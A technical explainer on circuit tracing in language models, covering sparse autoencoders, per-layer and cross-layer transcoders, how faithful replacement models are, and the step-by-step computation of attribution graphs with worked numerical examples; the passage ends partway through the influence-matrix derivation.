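# Circuit tracing through replacement models and how far a substitute can be trusted

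## How a language model computes and why its parts are hard to read

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a large language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what steps the network carries out. Developers don't write those steps in advance. They design a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts text well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

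The best-known form of circuit tracing comes from two papers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model of the time. Both papers replace the parts of the model that are hardest to read with a more readable approximation, then trace the steps of the approximation. The reasons for using a substitute lie in how a language model computes.

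### From prompt to probabilities

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model is a transformer, which first splits text into tokens: words, word fragments and punctuation marks. This prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any depth is just the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

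The prediction comes from the stream at the last position, the one for "is". At the start, that vector holds nothing about Dallas, states or capitals. All of that information has to come from earlier positions, and only attention moves information between positions.

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head adds this vector to the stream at position $i$:

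$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $X$ stacks the streams up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The matrix $W_{QK}$, called the query-key or QK circuit, determines where the head reads from. The matrix $W_{OV}$, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies and how it writes the result. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and "Aunt" comes up again later. The QK circuit matches the two "Aunts" and directs the head to the token after the first one, and the OV circuit carries "Sally" forward.

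The split between the two circuits produces characteristic mistakes. If a single head makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after an earlier "keep", Elhage and colleagues write, it must also promote "in bay" and "at mind". This happens because the QK circuit connects "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit depends on all three words together. Circuit tracing also relies on the split, because once a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the rest of attention is linear.

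After attention comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. Neuron $u$ compares the stream with a fixed input pattern and passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and the MLP then adds up the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activity:

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

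$g$ is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the Dallas prompt, a group of neurons might respond to the stream at "Dallas" and add a vector that later layers treat as "Texas". MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding MLPs.

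At the end, the model multiplies the last position's stream by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token that leads another by two points is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Since every part of the network adds to the stream, the logit of "Austin" is a sum of direct contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP (setting aside normalization, a rescaling step). This sum can show that an MLP in a late layer raised the logit of "Austin", but it doesn't explain how the MLP came to do so, because the MLP's input already mixes the outputs of all the earlier parts.

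### Why single neurons mislead

The next step is to ask what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and most neurons appear to be polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Attention heads are no easier to interpret, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a network's architectural components are not the natural parts to divide it into.

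The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a combination of many neurons, instead of its own neuron. A small example shows why this can be useful. Suppose two properties of a text, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are usually zero. A network can store both in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recover the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. The recovery is exact when only one property is present, but when both are present they partly cancel. If each appears in one text in a hundred, independently of the other, both appear in only one text in ten thousand, so the network doubles its storage with few errors.

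In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this kind of problem and found that they learned the trick through training alone. When five properties were nearly always present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When properties were rarer, the networks stored more properties than they had dimensions. In runs with twenty properties and five dimensions, opposed pairs like the one above appeared first, followed by more intricate arrangements. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room because they contain a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models, but the pressure to share dimensions certainly exists there. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has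 dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have been writing to the stream.

Superposition doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it turns on in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument, together with failed attempts to train models without polysemantic neurons, led Bricken and colleagues to look for readable units in existing models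 instead.

### Features from a sparse dictionary

If concepts lie along directions that do not match the neurons, someone has to find the directions. Neuroscience and signal processing had posed much the same problem long before, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. Given many vectors $h$, find a dictionary $D$ of directions and, for each vector, a list of coefficients $z$ such that $h \approx Dz$ and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. For an activity vector $x$ it computes

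$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and training minimizes $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalizes activity, which pushes the SAE to use few directions at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activity vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary with 4,096 directions.

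Each unit of such a dictionary is a feature. It is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that people can name. "Feature" also has a looser sense, a property of the input that the network itself represents. Elhage and colleagues admitted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they could not define this sense satisfactorily, and whether the two senses coincide is an open question. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They preferred the SAE, which is built much like an MLP layer and is about as powerful, because a sufficiently powerful algorithm might find directions in the activity that the model itself cannot use.

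More recent work has weakened the premise that neurons are the wrong units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. That is as compact as an explanation built from SAE features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers measured the MLP's output vector. Measuring the neurons' own activity instead reduced the number of units needed about a hundredfold. On the city-to-capital task, the paper also identified small groups of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state.

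A small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if the individual neurons are hard to interpret, and evidence on their interpretability is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B against learned features. At their strongest activations, the neurons were about as interpretable as the features, but they were noticeably less interpretable over their wider range of activity. Learned features were also clearly better for narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the best-matching feature fired on the phrase itself in the text that activated it most, compared with close to zero for neurons. Calling neurons unreadable is therefore an overstatement, and the argument for using a dictionary of learned features rests mainly on weak activations and fine-grained concepts.

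### Circuits and interventions

Once researchers have identified units, they look for circuits, which are sparse subgraphs of the model's computation that underlie a particular behaviour. A circuit's nodes are units such as neurons or features, and its edges represent causal influence between them. A candidate circuit for the Dallas prompt would run from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature raises the logit of "Austin".

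A diagram like that is a hypothesis, and the standard test is an intervention, in which researchers change a unit's activity while the model runs and observe what follows. Ablation removes the unit's contribution by setting its activity either to zero or to its average over many texts. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use. Arora and colleagues ablated everything outside a proposed circuit and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form, then ablated the circuit alone and checked whether the preference disappeared.

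Ablation sets a feature's activity to zero, and steering sets it to another chosen value. For an SAE feature, both operations add $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activity vector, where $c$ is the desired value and $c = 0$ is ablation. If ablating the "Texas" feature lowers the logit of "Austin", the original model's answer depends on the feature's direction, $d_i$. The experiment does not show what produced the activity along that direction.

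### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An SAE cannot fill that gap because, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) observes, its training objective covers only the activity of one layer, not the computation that produced this activity or will use it. Suppose one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in the input of an MLP and another finds a "Texas" feature in its output. The MLP's neurons lie between them, more than ten thousand in a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, and each has its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons.

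A researcher can still measure the influence of one feature on the other for a given prompt. With $z$ for the earlier feature's activity, $z'$ for the later one's and $y$ for the MLP's activity, the usual estimate is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor is a problem because it changes with the prompt. A ReLU neuron passes changes on when it is active and blocks them when it is not, and whether it is active depends on everything else in the prompt. The estimate therefore holds for the prompt it was made on but may fail on others. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

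Researchers made the computation easier to follow by approximating it with transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes and reconstructs activity at the same location, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, so a researcher can trace the path from "Dallas" to "Texas" through features instead of neurons.

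Researchers who use transcoders trace the path through a substitute for the model. An SAE may have faults, but it describes activity that occurred in the original network. A transcoder is trained to produce close to the right output from a given input, and it can do so by a different route from the original. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their substitute may use different mechanisms from the model it replaces, and Lindsey and colleagues treat what they find in it as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers read the substitute because the original is unreadable, so they still need to establish what their findings tell them about the original.

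## What a replacement model is

A replacement model is the original language model with its MLPs swapped for transcoders. The embeddings, the attention heads, the normalization steps and the final matrix that produces the logits keep their original weights. The quality of the substitute therefore depends on the transcoders, which researchers have to train separately for each model they study.

### One transcoder per layer

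Dunefsky and colleagues took up an idea that others had suggested but not explored. Their transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the original MLP and with few units active at a time. For an MLP that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, the transcoder computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

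Each entry $a_i$ is the activity of one feature, and each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate the feature and how strongly. Its decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by $a_i$. Training minimizes

$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that the target is the MLP's real output. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse predictions.

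This design removes the obstacle that the Polish surnames illustrated in the previous section. No MLP neurons lie between two transcoder features, so the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $k$ at the same token is (normalization aside)

$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$$

Only $a_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can compute it from the weights without running any text. If it is large for a Polish-surname feature and zero for an English-surname feature, then the English-surname feature never directly activates feature $k$.

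The same method works on single tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would activate it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, before looking at any examples of it in use.

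Transcoders are useful here only if their features are no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and looked for a pattern in each feature without knowing its kind. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four SAE features. The sample is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but it gives no sign that they are harder. The largest model in their study had 1.4 billion parameters.

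### Features that write to later layers

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a new feature wherever a later MLP repeats an earlier one's computation, and such repetition is common. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially in magnitude from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. If ten MLPs in a row amplify "Texas", the PLT may have ten features that mean nearly the same thing.

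The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a single feature do this work. The feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

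JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then lets the input through unchanged, which suppresses weak activity. The sum collects what all features up to layer $\ell$ write there. In the third layer, for example, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{y}^{3} = W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to3}a^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to3}a^{2} + W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to3}a^{3}$$

A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its effect can differ from layer to layer.

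All the layers of a CLT train together, on the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term adds up the squared errors of all the reconstructions. The second again penalizes activity, with two refinements. One is the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so the penalty barely grows when a strongly active feature becomes more active (tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(6) is only 0.005 higher). The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, whereas the older one measured their total strength. The other refinement multiplies each feature's activity by the length of the single vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening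 the decoder vectors to compensate.

The extra decoders add many parameters and take a lot of compute to train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the parameter count of a CLT with $L$ layers, a residual stream of dimension $d$ and $ed$ features per layer as $\tfrac{1}{2}ed^2(L^2+3L)$. PLTs with equally many features need $2Led^2$, so a CLT is $(L+3)/4$ times as large, which is five times for 17 layers and almost eleven times for 40. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimated 3,844 hours.

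They judged the CLT worth the extra resources because it needs far fewer features than PLTs to reach a given quality, so with equal training compute it did as well or better. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller groups reached a similar conclusion in a joint report on circuit tracing with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In their tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs generally beat PLTs even with equal numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. The CLT's shortcuts also have a scientific drawback, because they can skip steps that the original model takes one layer at a time.

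### How it differs from an autoencoder and from a distilled model

A transcoder can have exactly the same architecture as an SAE and differ only in its training target, which determines what each can be used for. A transcoder needs only the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place, while an SAE on the MLP's output can compute its features only after the MLP has run.

Distillation also produces a substitute for a model, by training a second model to give the same outputs. It doesn't require the two models to compute those outputs in the same way. A distilled model could have half as many layers, and it could learn to answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt without representing Texas anywhere. A CLT is trained to match the original's MLP output at every layer, and it runs alongside the original's own attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that these constraints, together with a broad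 range of training text, would keep the substitute's steps close to the original's, but said they could not guarantee it.

In one experiment in the joint report, putting more weight on the outputs during training made the substitute better at imitating the model's answers but no better as an explanation of them. The contributors took finished transcoders for GPT-2 and trained them further on two goals combined, accurate reconstruction at each layer and agreement between the final outputs. They measured agreement by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the reconstructions stayed about as accurate as before. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors, fell from 0.723 to 0.705. That drop is small, and a different weighting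 of the goals might have avoided it.

### How closely the largest CLTs fit

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs have 17 layers. The largest of these had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. Its normalized reconstruction error averaged about 11.5 percent across layers, where zero is a perfect copy. On average, 88 features were active per token, fewer than one in 100,000.

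The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. With 235 features active per token, its error was 21.7 percent, nearly twice that of the other model's CLT, which had a third as many features. The best-known findings come from Haiku, the commercial model, so they rest on the less accurate of the two substitutes.

Researchers partly choose how many features are active. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because graphs with about that many were readable in their interface. For Haiku, they raised the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew to keep more features from becoming active. A weaker penalty would have allowed a closer fit but left more to interpret in each graph. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of active features.

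### Running the substitute

A direct way to test a replacement model is to run it and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. The run starts from the token embeddings and applies attention as usual. At each layer, the CLT computes its features from the current residual stream, and the sum of all feature outputs to that layer replaces the MLP's output.

The CLT's task is harder in the replacement model than it was in training, when its inputs always came from the original model. Now the first reconstruction is already slightly off, so the next layer's features receive inputs that differ from the training data, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

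Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model and the original had the same most likely token on 50 percent of the test prompts, using the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than PLTs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image-classifying transformer performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only late MLPs, but worse when they replaced all the MLPs at every position.

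The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so half is a better result than it may sound. They were short passages from the Pile, an open collection of training text, excluding its books. One breaks off in the middle of a patent's description of projectors, and the next word is "projected". Ameisen and colleagues kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80 percent, to leave out what they called "boring" tokens.

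That filter removed the confident predictions, on which a rough substitute would most easily have agreed with the original. A token with a probability of 80 percent or more has a logit at least $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.4$ above every rival's, so it stays on top despite a modest error in the logits. A token at 45 percent with a rival at 40 leads by only $\ln(45/40) \approx 0.12$, so a much smaller error can reverse the order. Some of the remaining disagreements may also be near misses, which a count of top tokens does not distinguish from complete failures.

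### Why 98 percent is not twice as good as 50

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since reported much higher figures in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied how Alibaba's Qwen-3 models handle a memory system that stores facts about a user between conversations, using PLTs with 163,840 features per layer. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7 percent of prompts for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3 percent for those with 4 and 8 billion. Each model was tested on 150 prompts, 50 for each of three tasks, so these rates amount to two and four disagreements.

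Their prompts, however, differ greatly from random passages from the Pile. Each follows a fixed template and ends partway through a line of structured output, so the model only has to fill in the next item. In the memory-updating task, the model is told to answer ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. In the fact-extraction task, the line already contains the word "User", and a verb usually follows. The original models may well have been confident on many of these prompts, and Mao and colleagues did not filter out confident predictions, whereas the Anthropic test did.

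A replacement model's agreement score can depend heavily on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a replacement model agrees with its original on 50 percent of hard prompts and 99 percent of easy ones. The same model would score 50 percent on a test with only hard prompts and 94 percent on a test with nine easy prompts for every hard one.

What a match with the original model shows also depends on how errors are treated. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which freezes attention and normalization and adds back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. This version matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence of the features' quality. Mao and colleagues do not specify whether they left these corrections out of their check. If they did, the result shows that the transcoders work well on these three templates,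 which is what their study needed. It doesn't show how they would perform on ordinary text, and it isn't a reason to rank them above Anthropic's CLTs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also urges caution about the 50 percent figure, which comes from a small model and short passages resembling the CLT's training text. The survey reports that fidelity tends to be higher on factual recall and grammar than on arithmetic or complex reasoning. Because an agreement rate describes only the substitute and prompts tested, a fair comparison would run both substitutes on the same prompts without the corrections and report the original model's confidence.

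### Who can build one

Anthropic's papers of March 2025 described CLTs for models that outsiders could not inspect. Two months later, Anthropic released an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs and a browser version that needs no programming. According to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues later described the library in *circuit-tracer* (2025) and reported that it could handle models with 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

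By May 2026, the documentation of *circuit-tracer* listed transcoders for these models:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen-3 | Alibaba | 0.6 to 14 billion | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 billion | CLT |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270 million to 27 billion | PLT |

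All of these models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The larger of the two CLTs for Gemma 2 has 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training a transcoder requires a record of the model's internal activity, so outsiders can train one only for models whose weights are public.

Training a CLT takes a good deal of work even when the model's weights are public. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that Anthropic has not released its training software, and they present an open alternative. They used it to train a CLT of about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The training data, a record of the model's activity on 300 million tokens, took up about 20 terabytes before compression. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explained roughly 70 to 80 percent of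 the variance in the MLP outputs.

Laboratories still use transcoders. Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia (2026), the website that hosts the browser version, announced support for transcoders from researchers at Meta. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), co-authored by Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, released the Qwen-3 transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method beyond language to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. CLTs have spread more slowly. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cited only a few applications outside the original papers, including a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers and an analysis of multilingual features. It attributed the shortage largely to the difficulty of training CLTs at scale.

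## How an attribution graph is computed

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one prediction. The plain replacement model disagrees with the original too often to serve as its basis. For each prompt, researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, and compute the graph from that. Software handles the early steps, while the later ones depend on people:

| Step | Result | Calculation or judgement |
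|---|---|---|
| Build the local replacement model | A copy that matches the original on this prompt | Calculation |
| Compute the edges | The direct effect of each node on every later node | Calculation |
| Compute influence | A score for each node's importance to the output | Calculation |
| Prune | A smaller graph | Calculation, with thresholds that people choose |
| Label the features | A short description of each feature | Judgement |
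| Group features into supernodes | A diagram with a handful of boxes | Judgement |

### The local replacement model

The researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records three things: the attention weights of every head, the number by which each normalization step divides the residual stream, and the output of every MLP. The local replacement model has transcoders in place of the MLPs, but it treats the recorded attention weights and normalization numbers as constants. It also adds a correction to each transcoder's output. If $y^{\ell}$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ really wrote and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction, the correction is

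$$\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

Suppose an MLP outputs the vector (2, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.7, 1.2). The correction is (0.3, −0.2), and adding it to the prediction restores the true output. The next layer receives the same input as in the original model, so errors can't build up from layer to layer, and the final logits also match the original's.

The match holds only for the prompt that supplied the constants. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

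### Why the effects become linear

In an ordinary transformer, strengthening a "Texas" feature could change where later heads attend, how much normalization scales the residual stream, and which MLP neurons are active. So no fixed number describes its effect on a later feature.

The local replacement model removes all three complications. Its attention weights and normalization numbers can't change, and it has features where the original has MLP neurons. A feature's output can now reach a later feature only by staying in the residual stream at its own position or by passing through an attention head to a later position. The head multiplies the output by a recorded attention weight and by its fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. If the recorded weight is 0.6, it stays 0.6 when the activity of "Texas" doubles, so the head delivers twice as much. When a route passes through several heads, their weights and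 matrices are multiplied together. The total effect of one feature on another is the sum over all routes between them.

One nonlinearity remains, the threshold that each feature applies to its own input, so the graph treats every feature as a separate node. If "Dallas" acts on "Austin" through "Texas", the graph has one edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin". Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

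### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one position, so a feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes.
- An error node stands for the correction $\epsilon^{\ell}$ at one layer and position.
- An output node stands for the logit of one likely next token. The *circuit-tracer* library includes the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability.

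Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes, and end at feature and output nodes. Embedding nodes have no incoming edges because the prompt is the starting point. Error nodes also have none, because the correction is a recorded vector and the graph does not show how the original model produced it.

The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity times the linear weight that connects them:

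$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ sums all the frozen routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target. The edge weight for a cross-layer feature sums the contributions from every layer it writes to on the way to the target, and for a per-layer feature this sum has one term. If no attention head is involved, $J_{\ell}$ is the identity, apart from normalization, and the weight is the dot product of decoder and encoder from the previous section.

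When the source is an embedding or error node, the embedding or correction vector replaces the product of the source's activity and its decoder vector. For an output node, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the token's vector in the final matrix minus the average vector over the vocabulary, so an edge into that node measures how much the source raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

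If a "Dallas" feature has activity 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. With a weight of −0.5, the edge would be −2, and "Dallas" would inhibit "Texas". The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the feature has a bias:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature's incoming edges add up to its input because the input is a dot product with the residual stream, which is a sum of pieces that each belong to one node. A feature with incoming edges of 5, 2 and −1 has an input of 6. If its threshold is 1.5, its activity is also 6. If its threshold is 7, it stays inactive and doesn't appear in the graph.

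The edges are therefore an exact breakdown of the local replacement model's activity on the prompt. Earlier methods for tracing features either set each feature to zero in turn, which was accurate but took one run of the model per feature, or estimated the effects from gradients, which was faster but less accurate. With the nonlinearities frozen, one backward pass (the procedure that training uses to find how each internal number affects a result) gives all the edges into a target. The software starts the pass with the target's encoder vector and multiplies the result at each earlier location by what the source node there wrote. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that a whole graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters, with a limit of 7,500 features per graph.

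### Influence over all paths

A direct edge doesn't show how important a node is, because much of a token's effect on the output passes through features. A small graph shows how to count the indirect effects. It has two tokens, A and B, one error node, two features, F and G, and one output:

| Target | Incoming edges | Shares of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 from A, 1 from the error node | 0.75 and 0.25 |
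| G | 2 from B | 1 |
| Output | 2 from F, 1 from G, 1 from the error node | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 |

The last column divides each edge by the target's total, so that the shares add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all its paths:

- Token A reaches the output only through F, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.
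- Token B reaches it only through G, so its influence is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.
- The error node has a direct path worth 0.25 and a path through F worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.375.

These three numbers add up to 1 because every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node. In this graph, the unexplained error matters as much as token A. Researchers grade graphs using scores that build on this kind of split.

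Here the shares also show how much the output would fall if a token were removed. Without token A, the input to F would fall from 4 to 1, the edge from F to the output from 2 to 0.5, and the output from 4 to 2.5, a drop of 37.5 percent. This assumes that F's threshold is low enough for F to stay active.

Real graphs have far too many paths to list, so the software uses matrices. Let $\mathbf{A}$ be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source (the bold letters have nothing to do with tokens A and B). The entries of $\mathbf{A}$ cover paths of one step, those of $\mathbf{A}^2$ cover paths of two steps, and so on. With the columns in the order A, B, error, F, G, output, the row for the output is

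$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{A}:&\quad (0,\ 0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0)\\
\mathbf{A}^2:&\quad (0.375,\ 0.25,\ 0.125,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)\\
\text{Sum}:&\quad (0.375,\ 0.25,\ 0.375,\ 0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0)
\end{aligned}$$

No path has three steps, so $\mathbf{A}^3$ is zero. In general the influence matrix is

$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

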